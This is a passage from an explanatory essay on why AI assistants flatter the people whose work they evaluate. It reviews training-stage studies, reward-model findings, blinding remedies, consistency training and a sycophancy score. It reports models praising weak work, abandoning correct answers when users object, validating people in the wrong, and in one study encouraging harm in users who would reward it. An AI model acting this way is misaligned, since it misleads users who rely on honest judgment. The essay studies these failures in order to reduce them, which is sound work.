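Training on approval can make an assistant flatter people, as the experiment with simulated users showed and the GPT-4o update suggested. But a model may also pick up flattery earlier, from the text it learns to imitate. If so, an assistant could still call our writer's essay nearly ready even if the company didn't train it on her thumbs-up.

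### The case against human feedback

The usual explanation for flattery in AI evaluators is training on human feedback, and much of the evidence for it comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They asked five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems. Then they repeated each request with an extra sentence, such as "I really like the argument" or "I wrote the argument", and had GPT-4 judge whether the comments had become more positive. They often had, and when the user claimed to dislike the text, the comments became more negative. The text was the same every time, so an evaluator that judged only the text would have had no reason to change its comments.

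*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* tested whether human raters encourage flattery, using 15,000 comparisons from Bai and colleagues' data, in which crowd workers judged replies in their own conversations. GPT-4 labelled each pair of replies on 23 features, including which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the workers' choices when the others were equal. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. The workers also favoured truthful replies.

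Sharma and colleagues then studied the reward model that Anthropic had trained partly on this data and used to train Claude 2. When they generated up to 32 replies to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest, the chosen replies were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 began to repeat users' mistakes more often, and its comments on texts depended more on what the user thought of them. The same reward model could therefore increase or reduce the same behaviour, depending on how developers used it and which model they started from.

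Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so the researchers suspected pre-training and supervised fine-tuning as well. They also argued that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy would have trained it out. They concluded only that human preferences were probably part of the cause.

Another of their experiments suggests that raters can reward agreement without wanting to be agreed with. Crowd workers compared convincing replies that endorsed a misconception with replies that corrected it and explained the error. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to spot. The workers had not stated these misconceptions and could not look anything up, so some who chose the wrong reply probably believed it.

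### Flattery at each stage of training

*Don't Blame The Preferences*, by Yang, Zehr and colleagues, points out that later papers often repeated this explanation but rarely tested it against earlier stages of training. The researchers tested three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, because copies from every major training stage were available.

The researchers used three existing tests. In the first, the model answered maths and medical questions, and a simulated user then insisted on a wrong answer, sometimes claiming to be an expert or citing an invented paper. The score is the share of these challenges that turned a right answer into a wrong one. In the second, users described themselves and their opinions, then asked the model for its view on philosophy, politics or language research. The score is how often the model sided with the user, so 50% is neutral. The third test asked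 for personal advice, and its score averages four measures, including how often the model validated the user's feelings and how often it avoided giving direct guidance.

| Test | Model | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping right answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Dropping right answers | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
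| Dropping right answers | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Siding with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Siding with opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Siding with opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Personal advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Personal advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

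Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, lowered it in four and made no difference in one. In every comparison, the fine-tuned model's score was already at least 92% of the preference-trained model's. The largest increase after fine-tuning, 11.7 points in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, came in a final stage that did not use anyone's approval and rewarded answers that a program could check.

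These results are strong evidence that preference training did not create most of the sycophancy in these models. But the 92% figure makes preference training's contribution look too small, because it includes agreement that a neutral model would also show. For example, Tülu 3 sided with users' opinions 84.8% of the time after fine-tuning and 92.0% after preference training, so the first score was 92% of the second. Counting only agreement above the neutral point of 50%, it was 83%. Preference training also accounted for 7.2 of the 19.9 points that Tülu 3 gained on this test between pre-training and the end of preference training, or just over a third.

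Averaging also hides a large change in the advice test. When OLMo 3 advised people whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, preference training increased the share of replies that validated them from 74.0% to 87.6%. The model's overall score rose by only 4 points because two of the other three measures fell slightly. Validating someone who has behaved badly resembles overpraising a weak essay much more than changing an answer about arithmetic does.

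The researchers also searched the training data for sycophancy. They found a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished agreeing with a user from disagreeing, then measured how strongly each training example produced that pattern. Fine-tuning and preference-training examples scored about the same on average, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples.

This evidence is weaker than the test scores because the measure probably picks up more than flattery. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset consisted of school maths problems, and the researchers noticed that high-scoring examples often contained named people and cheerful words. The measure still gives the usual explanation some support, because replies marked as preferred scored higher on average than rejected ones for all three models.

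### Preferences that came from AI models

*Don't Blame The Preferences* provides little evidence about the preferences of people like our writer, because AI models supplied most of the preferences in these datasets. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, describe how developers built two of them. For nearly half of OLMo 3's pairs, the developers took one reply from a large model and one from a much smaller model, and marked the large model's reply as better without anyone comparing the two. GPT-4.1 judged a similar number of pairs. A GPT model also judged the pairs for Tülu 3, and SmolLM3's developers built their dataset from Tülu 3's.

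These models learned from the pairs through direct preference optimisation or a close variant, which makes preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reward model. Blank and colleagues found that this stage could greatly increase sycophancy. They took 1,000 factual questions that the model had answered correctly and had a user object to each answer without suggesting another. OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training, but Tülu 3 switched slightly less often after preference training than before.

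The 20-point rise for OLMo 3 is larger than the 3.3 points in the table above, probably because the simulated users in the table insisted on a particular wrong answer. Blank and colleagues found that every model they tested switched more often when the user named an alternative. After fine-tuning, OLMo 3 already gave way to this stronger pressure most of the time, so preference training had less room to raise that rate.

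The large model that supplied many of the preferred replies was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to abandon a correct answer when challenged. Training on the difference between the two models' replies apparently passed this tendency on, although the replies themselves looked harmless. The increase did not come from examples of flattery, since when only one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false assumption, that reply was preferred just 10.6% of the time. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's replies counted as better, reduced sycophancy to 0.6%.

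The effect of preference training on sycophancy depends on who or what supplied the preferences. Preference training can therefore make a model more sycophantic even if no human approves of flattery. A drop in sycophancy during such training also does not show that authors' ratings are harmless.

Some datasets contain choices made by users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human preferences and had an AI judge score how strongly each reply validated what the user had said. In all three, people preferred the more validating reply more often than the less validating one. The gap between the two shares of comparisons was 8.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on competing replies, 10.6 points in the crowd workers' data from Bai and colleagues, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset built from the choices of people recruited in five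 countries to capture diverse values. Ties were the most common result in each dataset.

A preference for validation is harmless when the user is right, and many of the larger gaps came from such cases. When users made unverifiable claims about their own actions or work, the gap was still 7.9 points in Chatbot Arena and 8.6 points in the crowd workers' data, but −1.5 points in Community Alignment. Our writer's remark that this is her best work might well be such a claim. The differences between datasets would make sense if people reward validation more when they are judging replies to themselves. But the datasets also differ in their questions, replies and instructions, any of which could be the cause.

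### Opinions, objections and drafts

None of the three tests in *Don't Blame The Preferences* requires a model to comment on something the user has made, and they don't all measure the same thing. Our writer gives her opinion before the assistant says anything. If the assistant then tells her about the Christmas problem and she objects, it has to decide whether to change its judgment.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that sycophancy in these situations develops differently over training. They tested 13 copies of models from five families on multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a claim such as "I think the answer is B" or attributing the claim to a professor or a stranger. They recorded whether the claim changed the model's answer and how much it changed the model's probabilities.

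The distinction affects any before-and-after comparison. Suppose a model favours the right answer over a wrong one by 4 to 1, and a user's remark cuts those odds eightfold, to 1 to 2, so the model gives the wrong answer. After further training, the model favours the right answer by 100 to 1, and the same remark cuts the odds twentyfold, to 5 to 1. The model now keeps the right answer, so an ordinary test would record an improvement, even though the user's opinion has more influence than before. Yao and colleagues found that training after the first stage did make models much firmer in their answers, whether right or wrong.

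Claims included in the question influenced every model after pre-training alone, and a professor's claim influenced them more than one from a stranger who was usually wrong. Later training mostly kept this ranking of sources. But when a user simply objected to an answer the model had just given, the pre-trained models mostly kept the answer, while later versions dropped it more often. This change was already present after supervised fine-tuning. In Tülu 3 it was strongest at that point and preference training weakened it, whereas in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

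If the same holds for essays, an assistant's response to the writer's opening remark partly predates any training on ratings, while its readiness to withdraw criticism when she objects comes from the process of turning the model into an assistant. That is a big assumption, because choosing a letter is very different from writing comments on an essay.

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) used moral judgments instead, testing 741 copies of 30 models saved at different points in training. They showed each copy a short account of something the user had done, a verdict already written as the assistant's, and the user's disagreement with it. In most models, the tendency to switch to the user's view appeared before the later stages of training, which then raised or lowered it modestly. In OLMo 3, it rose sharply when developers began mixing instructions and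 answers into the later part of pre-training.

The overall amount of switching was often set early, but the particular cases in which a model switched were settled during later training, mostly in the preference stage for models that had one. Two assistants built from the same pre-trained model could therefore be equally sycophantic on average but flatter different people. A company that trains on authors' ratings thus has reason to check which drafts its assistant overrates, as well as how many.

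### Approval passed on through examples

If flattery comes from supervised fine-tuning, the developers who chose the examples seem responsible, rather than the users who gave the ratings. But many of the examples that *Don't Blame The Preferences* examined were written by other AI models that had already been through preference training. The paper acknowledges that its method cannot detect any influence this earlier training had on the examples.

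A model can learn flattery from another model that was trained on approval. Suppose one company trains an assistant on authors' thumbs-ups until it praises most drafts, and a second company fine-tunes its own model to imitate 100,000 sample comments written by that assistant. The second model would be flattering right after fine-tuning, so tests of each stage would rule out its own preference training as the source. But the flattery would still have come from the first company's approval training. A model could also pick up flattery this way during pre-training, because text collected from the web since late 2022 includes many conversations with chatbots.

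Two comparisons with human writing fit this explanation. On the open-ended advice questions, people's replies validated the user 19% of the time, compared with 65% to 84% for the three fine-tuned models, so the models had not simply learned to answer as ordinary people do. The researchers also scored people's Reddit replies and found less of their internal marker of sycophancy than in either kind of training data. They treat this result as preliminary because human replies also differ from AI-written ones in style. Developers may have deliberately picked warm, encouraging examples, which would produce the same gap without any earlier approval training.

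Inherited approval cannot explain all sycophancy, because researchers found sycophancy in pre-trained models before chatbots were widely used. Yao and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Perez and others in which large pre-trained models agreed with users' stated opinions. Training on human feedback neither added to this agreement nor removed it. People often write for readers who share their views, so a model trained to continue human text has many examples of agreement to copy. The finding may not apply to every model, since a later rerun of part of the study found little or no sycophancy in OpenAI's pre-trained models.

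None of these studies isolated the effect of letting authors do the rating, which would require training two otherwise identical evaluators, one on authors' ratings and the other on ratings from people with no stake in the work. On present evidence, approval training is one of several causes of flattery. Flattery can occur without it, and how much it adds depends on whose approval a company uses and how heavily the company trains on that approval.

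### Anticipation and selection

However much approval contributes to flattery, it works differently on AI models than on most of the people in the earlier experiments. A manager who dreads a meeting with an employee raises the employee's rating beforehand. This is conformity by anticipation, in which an evaluator foresees how an audience will react and adjusts the judgment accordingly. AI models conform by selection, in which the audience reacts first and the kinds of judgments it liked then become more common, without the evaluator having to foresee anything.

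Selection can also work on people. A website might send drafts to 100 freelance editors, half of them gentle and half strict, and assign work according to how often writers approve of the edits. If writers approve of 80% of gentle edits and 40% of strict ones, the gentle editors will get two-thirds of the work in the next round and four-fifths in the round after that. The average edit becomes more lenient, although no editor has changed how they work. Approval training acts in much the same way on a model's possible replies, making the ones people approve of more likely.

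Managers and experimental participants also had something to lose, such as a good working relationship or a stranger's respect, while an assistant may have no such concern. Batzner and colleagues suggest the more neutral term "agreeableness bias" for studies that do not measure how people perceive a model's replies.

People and models may also behave differently once they have committed to a position. Tetlock's participants thought in simpler terms when they had taken a position and expected to defend it. In tests by Yao and colleagues, most models trained as assistants readily gave up their answer when the user named a different one, and several did so almost as often when they had strongly favoured their own. The comparison is loose because nobody had yet contradicted Tetlock's participants.

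The two processes should also produce different behaviour when the audience is absent. In Ilgen and Knowlton's experiment, raters gave poor performers lower marks when the performers would not see the marks. A model that has become lenient through training should be just as lenient in a conversation that nobody will rate, because the earlier ratings have already changed it. A developer could test this by telling the model that its comments will not be rated, but if the comments became harsher, the model might just be responding to that sentence as it would to any other instruction.

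Selection can also produce behaviour that looks like anticipation. The model trained by Williams and colleagues learned to identify the few users who would reward harmful encouragement and to respond sensibly to everyone else. A person who did this would be anticipating each user's reaction. The model may have learned only which replies succeeded with which descriptions of users, but a user who received the encouragement would not notice the difference.

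### Which human findings carry over

Research on how people rate their evaluators applies best to AI, because humans give the ratings in both cases. Scientists preferred favourable reviews of their own papers, and Italian students tended to give lower ratings to the teachers who helped them most. A company that trains a model on ratings like these will reinforce the same preferences, even if the model is otherwise unlike a human reviewer.

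Selecting for approval should also make AI evaluators lenient mainly towards poor work, as raters have been found to be, because an honest verdict on a good draft will earn approval anyway.

Findings that depend on people expecting to be questioned, such as the more careful thinking of those who did not know their audience's views, are less likely to apply to an AI assistant. The same is true of the leniency that comes from dreading a face-to-face meeting. Telling an assistant that an expert will question its comments may improve them, because careful writing often follows such statements in its training text, but a developer would have to test this on the assistant rather than rely on Tetlock's results.

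One effect in the workplace experiments did not depend on a meeting. Supervisors were more lenient about moderately poor work when they had merely seen a subordinate's high opinion of it. Something similar is plausible in AI assistants, because pre-trained models already shift towards opinions in the prompt.

People also need to know or guess what an audience thinks before they can agree with it, as does a model that adapts its verdict to each author. But selection can produce leniency without that knowledge. If most authors reward praise, training can make favourable verdicts more common for every draft, including those submitted without comment. Our writer could delete her remark about her best work, and the model could still tell her that the essay is nearly ready because earlier authors rewarded praise.

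## Keeping the author's opinion from the evaluator

Our writer could leave out her remark about her best work, or a company could remove it before its assistant reads her message. Either way, the assistant would know less about her opinion, and Tetlock's participants thought more carefully when they didn't know their audience's views. Employers can similarly hide employees' opinions of their own work from managers, and one company did so by accident.

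### A year without self-ratings

Bohnet, Hauser and Kristal, in *Can Gender and Race Dynamics in Performance Appraisals Be Disrupted?*, studied appraisals from 2015 to 2018 at a financial services company where managers could not see employees' self-ratings in 2016. Employees rate themselves on a 5-point scale in October, and managers give their own ratings in November. In 2016 employees did not know that managers would not see their self-ratings, and the average self-rating was the same as in other years.

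| | 2015, 2017 and 2018 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Average self-rating | 3.52 | 3.52 |
| Average manager rating | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| Correlation of manager rating with self-rating | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Correlation of manager rating with the previous year's | 0.38 | 0.43 |

Managers gave lower ratings and followed the self-ratings less closely, as one would expect from laboratory experiments like Klimoski and Inks's. But both changes were small. The average rating fell by about 4% of a standard deviation, and most of the correlation with self-ratings remained, as it should if managers and employees were judging the same work. The company gave managers targets for how many employees should receive each rating, which limited how much the average could change. Since nobody chose the year at random, something else about 2016 may have contributed.

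Managers seem to have anchored on their own past ratings instead of on the self-ratings. Their 2016 ratings were more closely related to the ones they had given the year before, when they had seen the self-ratings, so an employee's high opinion of himself in 2015 could still raise his rating in 2016. Bohnet and colleagues had no record of which managers looked up old ratings, so they also examined first-year employees, who had no earlier ratings. New men's average rating was 0.12 points lower in 2016 than in the other years and new women's was 0.05 points lower, compared with 0.03 for the whole workforce.

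Hiding self-ratings does not always hurt the person being rated. Women of colour rated themselves lowest, yet among newcomers in 2016 the ratings they received were on a par with those of White employees. The group was small, and Bohnet and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive.

The accident removed the employees' stated opinions, but most managers still met their employees in December to go over the ratings. According to Harvard Gazette's *Why self-appraisals may not be best way to judge job performance* (2025), the company later stopped sharing self-ratings with managers altogether. Bohnet told the *Gazette* that employees can still rate themselves and discuss the result once their managers have decided.

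### How an AI evaluator picks up the author's opinion

An author can reveal her opinion to an AI assistant by how she words a question. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, such as naming a cat or choosing between job offers. Each decision had two defensible options, and Parikh asked about both so that a model's own preference would cancel out. The models could answer only yes or no.

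The models answered yes 48% of the time when the user asked "Is Luna the better choice?", 41% when the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?", and 68% when that sentence ended in "maybe?" instead. The drop after "right?" came mainly from newer models, which might seem to have learned not to flatter people who want agreement.

But when the user said "I've settled on Luna" and then asked the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. One GPT-5.6 model agreed 28 points less often than usual after "right?" and 48 points more often after the plain statement. Newer models seem to have learned to resist a particular kind of sentence, but the user's preference still influences them. Our writer's remark that this is her best work is also a plain statement. However, going along with someone's choice of cat name is harmless, and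 a one-word answer is very different from comments on an essay.

Wrong opinions about facts are a stricter test. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 models on more than 42,000 factual questions, with and without a user's opinion, and worded the opinion in 21 ways. Accuracy fell most, by 29 percentage points to 28%, when the wording presented a wrong answer as a shared belief: "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" Attributing the wrong answer to an expert caused the next largest drop, 16 points.

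In Seo and colleagues' study, opinions that the user was "not very sure" about had the least influence, whereas Parikh's models agreed more often with the tentative "maybe?" than with the confident "right?". The tasks may explain the difference. The claim that Luna is "maybe" the better choice is weaker and so easier to agree with, but Seo and colleagues required models to name an answer. Either way, a filter that looked only for confident opinions would miss some that influence the model.

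Users' claims of authority over the model made little difference. Accuracy differed by at most two points between users who said they would evaluate the response and users who said they always trusted AI expertise. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports a similar result for users' claims of expertise. These claims changed each model's rate of agreement by no more than 4.4 points, although models agreed with users' wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. These results fit the idea that training has already shaped how models respond to opinions, whether or not they expect the user to judge them.

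An author's opinion can also reach the evaluator from outside the current message, because many assistants store a profile of the user or retrieve earlier conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on claims that called for correction or caution, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the invented person making the claim. Placing the profile just before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. All 14 models agreed more, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

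Past conversations had a smaller effect. Long conversations revealing a person's personality and views raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, even when that person wasn't the user, while a long series of science and maths questions lowered it by 1.5 points. The tests were deliberately demanding, and real profiles may contain less useful clues. Still, if our writer deleted her remark, her assistant might have a record of her saying last month how much she wanted to be published.

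### Judging before seeing the author's view

The simplest remedy is to tell the assistant to ignore what the author thinks. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this kind of instruction on decisions such as whether to approve a loan. They compared a model's answers to the same case with and without the applicant's race and gender. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, including this information typically changed the odds of a yes by a factor of about 4. When they told the model to answer as if it did not know the information, the factor rose to more than 200. The instruction also moved GPT-4.1's answers further from those it gave without the information.

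The instructions reduced some of the average favouritism towards particular groups, but the models could not work out what they would have said without the information. People are bad at this too. Unlike with a person, a developer can open a new conversation with a copy of the model that has never seen the information and ask it. When Christian and Mazor gave models the answers of these uninformed copies, the models became much less sycophantic.

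Models are less reliable at removing the information themselves. When Christian and Mazor let the two models consult a fresh copy and told them to ignore race and gender, the models consulted the copy in only 30% and 24% of cases. Qwen also left gendered pronouns in 78% of the questions it passed on. Even when the copy answered without the information, models sometimes overruled it in the user's favour. A developer can at least see when a model overrules the copy, which is impossible if the only verdict comes from a model that has read everything.

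For our writer, a separate program could remove her opinion of the essay and her hopes for Friday from her message, but keep the draft and the fact that it is for a magazine. A fresh copy of the assistant, with no access to her profile or past conversations, would then read what remains and give a verdict with reasons. After the company saved that verdict, the main assistant would read her full message and write a reply, which it could word kindly without changing the saved verdict.

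The order also matters for people. Participants in Tetlock's 1989 experiment hardly shifted when they gave their ratings before writing down their thoughts. An AI evaluator needs the saved record more than a person does, because assistants often abandon a correct answer when the user objects.

### Training a model to ignore the opinion

A developer can use consistency training to teach a model to answer as if the author's opinion were not there, instead of removing the opinion from every message. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of this training in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*.

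Both versions start with a clean prompt, such as a request for comments on an essay, and a second prompt that adds a cue, such as the writer's opinion of the essay. In the first version, the model answers the clean prompt, and the developer trains it to give the same answer to the prompt with the cue. In the second, the developer trains the model so that its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, are the same for the text the two prompts share. Neither version requires anyone to write an ideal answer.

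Irpan and colleagues tested the resulting models on multiple-choice questions for which the user suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model did not follow the suggestion.

| Model | Before training | Trained to match answers | Trained to match activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
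| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The four Gemma models improved by about 10 to 15 points, and Gemini, which already resisted most suggestions, improved less. Accuracy on questions without a suggestion changed by at most 2.5 points.

These tests used only wrong suggestions, so a model could do well by ignoring users. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models with four kinds of consistency training and tested them with correct suggestions as well. On questions the models got wrong by themselves, the correct suggestions lost about as much influence as the wrong ones. The models had learned to give users' suggestions less weight without learning to tell correct suggestions from wrong ones.

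How well the training worked also depended on where the suggestion appeared. Gupta and colleagues had always placed it before the question during training. In one test on a Llama model, the version that matches activations removed 82% of the harmful influence of suggestions placed before the answer options, but only 17% when they came afterwards. Varying the position during training helped one of the methods work on suggestions at the end of the prompt. If a company trained its assistant only on messages that open with the author's opinion, the assistant might still flatter authors who give their opinion in the last line.

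A more basic problem is that consistency training uses the model's own answer to the clean prompt as the standard. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a model behaves well without the cue. If an assistant rates most weak essays as nearly ready when the prompt includes nothing about their authors, consistency training will teach it to do the same when the prompt includes such information.

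Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested a broader range of such methods on models they had deliberately given bad habits. To produce sycophancy, they trained models on maths problems in which the user's answer was always right, after which the models also confirmed wrong answers. They then applied seven methods of making a model more consistent, including the two that Irpan and colleagues used. Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12 to 42% of runs. The results show that making a sycophantic model more consistent can make it more sycophantic, but they do not directly test hiding an opinion, because five of the seven methods do not compare prompts with and without a cue.

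### Testing with opposite opinions

A developer who hides opinions or trains a model to ignore them needs to know whether the remedy has worked. Essays have no answer key, but the developer can still check whether the verdict changes when the author's opinion does. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, turned this idea into a score. They ask a model the same question twice, once with a sentence nudging it towards an answer and once with a sentence nudging it away. Over many questions, the score is

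S = log₁₀[(P₁ + τ) ÷ (P₂ + τ)]

P₁ is the share of questions on which the model gives that answer when nudged towards it, and P₂ is the share when nudged away. The tiny constant τ prevents division by zero. Suppose an assistant calls 60% of essays ready when their authors say they are certain the essays are ready, and 30% when the authors say they are certain the essays are not ready. The score is log₁₀(60 ÷ 30), or about 0.3. A score of zero means the nudge makes no overall difference, and a negative score means the model tends to go against it.

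Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models on disputes from a Reddit forum, choices between two written answers, and debate questions. Nearly all the average scores were positive. On the Reddit disputes, they ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3. Mistral's score means it was roughly three times as likely to give a verdict when nudged towards it as when nudged away. Because the score is a ratio, it can become very large when P₂ is close to zero. Mistral scored 5.97 in one set of written-answer comparisons, which required it to almost never choose the answer when nudged away from it.

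The researchers also tried to reduce the scores on the debate questions. Telling models not to be sycophantic helped some and made others worse. A longer prompt with ten worked examples was much more effective. In each example, the model identified what the user was suggesting, considered what it would say if the user had suggested the opposite, answered from general knowledge, and then reached a conclusion. With strongly worded opinions, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02. Claude Haiku 4.5 already tended to disagree with users, and the prompt made it disagree more, so considering the opposite view can overcorrect.

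The test detects whether an evaluator adapts to an author's opinion, but it cannot detect leniency that applies to everyone. An assistant that calls 95% of essays ready, whatever their authors say, scores zero, so a score of zero does not show that an evaluator is accurate.

### Why an author's hopes are never fully unknown

That kind of leniency can persist if the evaluator never learns what any author thinks. In the reward used earlier, r = q + b·g, q is accuracy, g is 1 for a favourable verdict, and b is the author's taste for praise. Hiding the author's opinion leaves all three unchanged and only prevents the evaluator from telling one author's b from another's, so training responds to the average b.

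Suppose 80% of authors have b = 1.5 and the rest, who value only accuracy, have b = 0. The average is 1.2, above the threshold of 1 at which the assistant starts to do better by flattering the author of a flawed draft. As before, suppose the assistant starts by flattering such authors 20% of the time and the company trains it hard, with β = 0.1. If the assistant can tell from authors' remarks which kind they are, training produces the first row of the table. If the company removes all such remarks, both in training and in use, training produces the second row.

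| | Flattery of authors who like praise | Flattery of authors who want only accuracy | Flattery overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions visible | 97% | Almost 0% | 78% |
| Opinions hidden | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Hiding opinions reduces flattery overall, but the assistant now flatters people who wanted the truth and would have received it if they could have said so.

Hiding opinions reduces flattery much more when few authors reward it than when most do. In the earlier example, 2% of authors had b = 1.5 and the rest had b = 0.5, and training raised flattery of the 2% to 97%. With opinions hidden, training would respond to the average b of 0.52, and flattery would fall to about 0.2% for everyone. Hiding opinions would have protected the vulnerable minority in a case like the one Williams and colleagues simulated.

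Most authors probably want a favourable evaluation. Employees at the financial company rated themselves 0.3 points higher on average than their managers did, and scientists usually preferred the favourable review of their own paper. An evaluator can therefore guess what an author hopes to hear without being told anything about her. Our writer's draft gives further clues, since someone who has polished an essay for a magazine probably hopes to hear that it's ready.

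Participants in Tetlock's experiment had no particular reason to expect a stranger to favour or oppose capital punishment, so they could not gain approval by leaning one way. By contrast, even an author who has said nothing about her essay is much more likely to welcome praise than criticism. Removing an author's remark about her essay hides how strongly she feels, and occasionally that she dislikes the draft, but the evaluator's best guess is still that she would prefer praise.

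### What the evaluator loses

Authors also say things that a good evaluator needs to know. Suppose our writer had added, "I'm not sure the shop figures prove much." A strict filter would delete this because it is an opinion about her own work, but it is also the best available clue to the Christmas problem. In the tests by Seo and colleagues, all 14 models were more accurate when the user suggested the right answer than when the user suggested nothing. An evaluator that never sees the author's comments loses that help.

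Her Friday deadline is another example. It doesn't affect whether the evidence supports the argument, but it does affect the advice. With two days left, she might do best to drop the claim about shop takings, whereas with a month she could look for figures from other streets. Similarly, employees know about work their managers never saw. Bohnet and colleagues note that firms ask for self-ratings partly to give employees a voice and make the process seem fairer.

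Harvard Kennedy School suggests withholding self-ratings only until managers have submitted their initial ratings. An AI evaluator could likewise judge the essay first and then read everything the author said. It would need a rule for what may change its verdict. If she explained that the shops had compared their takings with the previous Christmas, the objection would be much weaker, and the evaluator should revise its verdict. It should not do so just because she said she had worked on the essay for months.

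A company could enforce this rule by requiring the evaluator to state the new fact behind any revision and by showing the writer both its original and revised verdicts. She could then see how it judged her essay before learning her opinion, though she would still rate the evaluator with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

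## Rewarding how the judgment was reached

The company could ask our writer how well the assistant supported its objections, instead of asking her for a thumbs-up. It could also have someone check the reasoning while ignoring the verdict. Both are forms of process accountability, which holds the evaluator responsible for its reasoning rather than its verdict. The usual argument for it is that flattery becomes less useful, because the evaluator has to produce a good argument and can't just change its verdict to please the writer. Psychologists have tested process accountability on people many times, but seldom with an audience that hoped for a particular answer.

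### Process and outcome in the laboratory

In an early comparison, *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked participants to estimate probabilities and held some accountable for their procedure and others for their results. They argued that demanding good results doesn't tell people how to get them, like shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter.

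Later summaries of these experiments differ. *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's dissertation on accountability, reports that people who answered for their process gave more accurate probabilities than people who answered for outcomes. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) reports that process accountability did not improve overall accuracy. It improved calibration in the first experiment, so things people called 70% likely came closer to being true 70% of the time. In the second it improved discrimination, the ability to give true things higher probabilities than false ones. It also made people use irrelevant information more often, as it had when Tetlock and Boettger's participants predicted Robert's grades.

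The benefit also seems to depend on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgments from several clues. In the simple tasks, each clue added a fixed amount to the answer, and people held accountable for their process did better than people held accountable for outcomes. In the complex tasks, the effect of one clue depended on the others, and this advantage disappeared. The researchers propose that process accountability helps people work out a rule and apply it, but does not help them compare a new case with cases they remember. Patil and colleagues describe the result for complex tasks more strongly, as an advantage for outcome accountability.

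Judging an essay is more like the complex tasks. Closing a street in late November is fine, and a rise in takings after a closure would normally be decent evidence that the closure helped. These facts are a problem for our writer only when combined, so a reader who carefully marked the evidence, the structure and the style one at a time could still miss the problem.

Most earlier studies had compared process accountability with outcome accountability, so a difference between them could mean either that one helps or that the other does harm. Hoffmann and colleagues instead compared people who had to justify their judgments with people who did not. Participants estimated how toxic pictured bugs were, on a scale from 0 to 50, using features such as leg length. They made 250 practice estimates and saw the right answer after each one. In 20 of these rounds, chosen at random, some participants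 also had to explain their estimate well enough for another person to reproduce it. The complex version of the task had 144 participants and the simple version had 110.

Having to justify their estimates did not change people's accuracy or strategy. On new bugs, people who had practised justifying their estimates had a typical error of 6.2 points in both versions. People who had only made estimates had a typical error of 5.5 points in the complex version and 5.8 in the simple one. Justifying did not make people more likely to use a rule instead of remembered examples, but it made them slightly less confident immediately afterwards.

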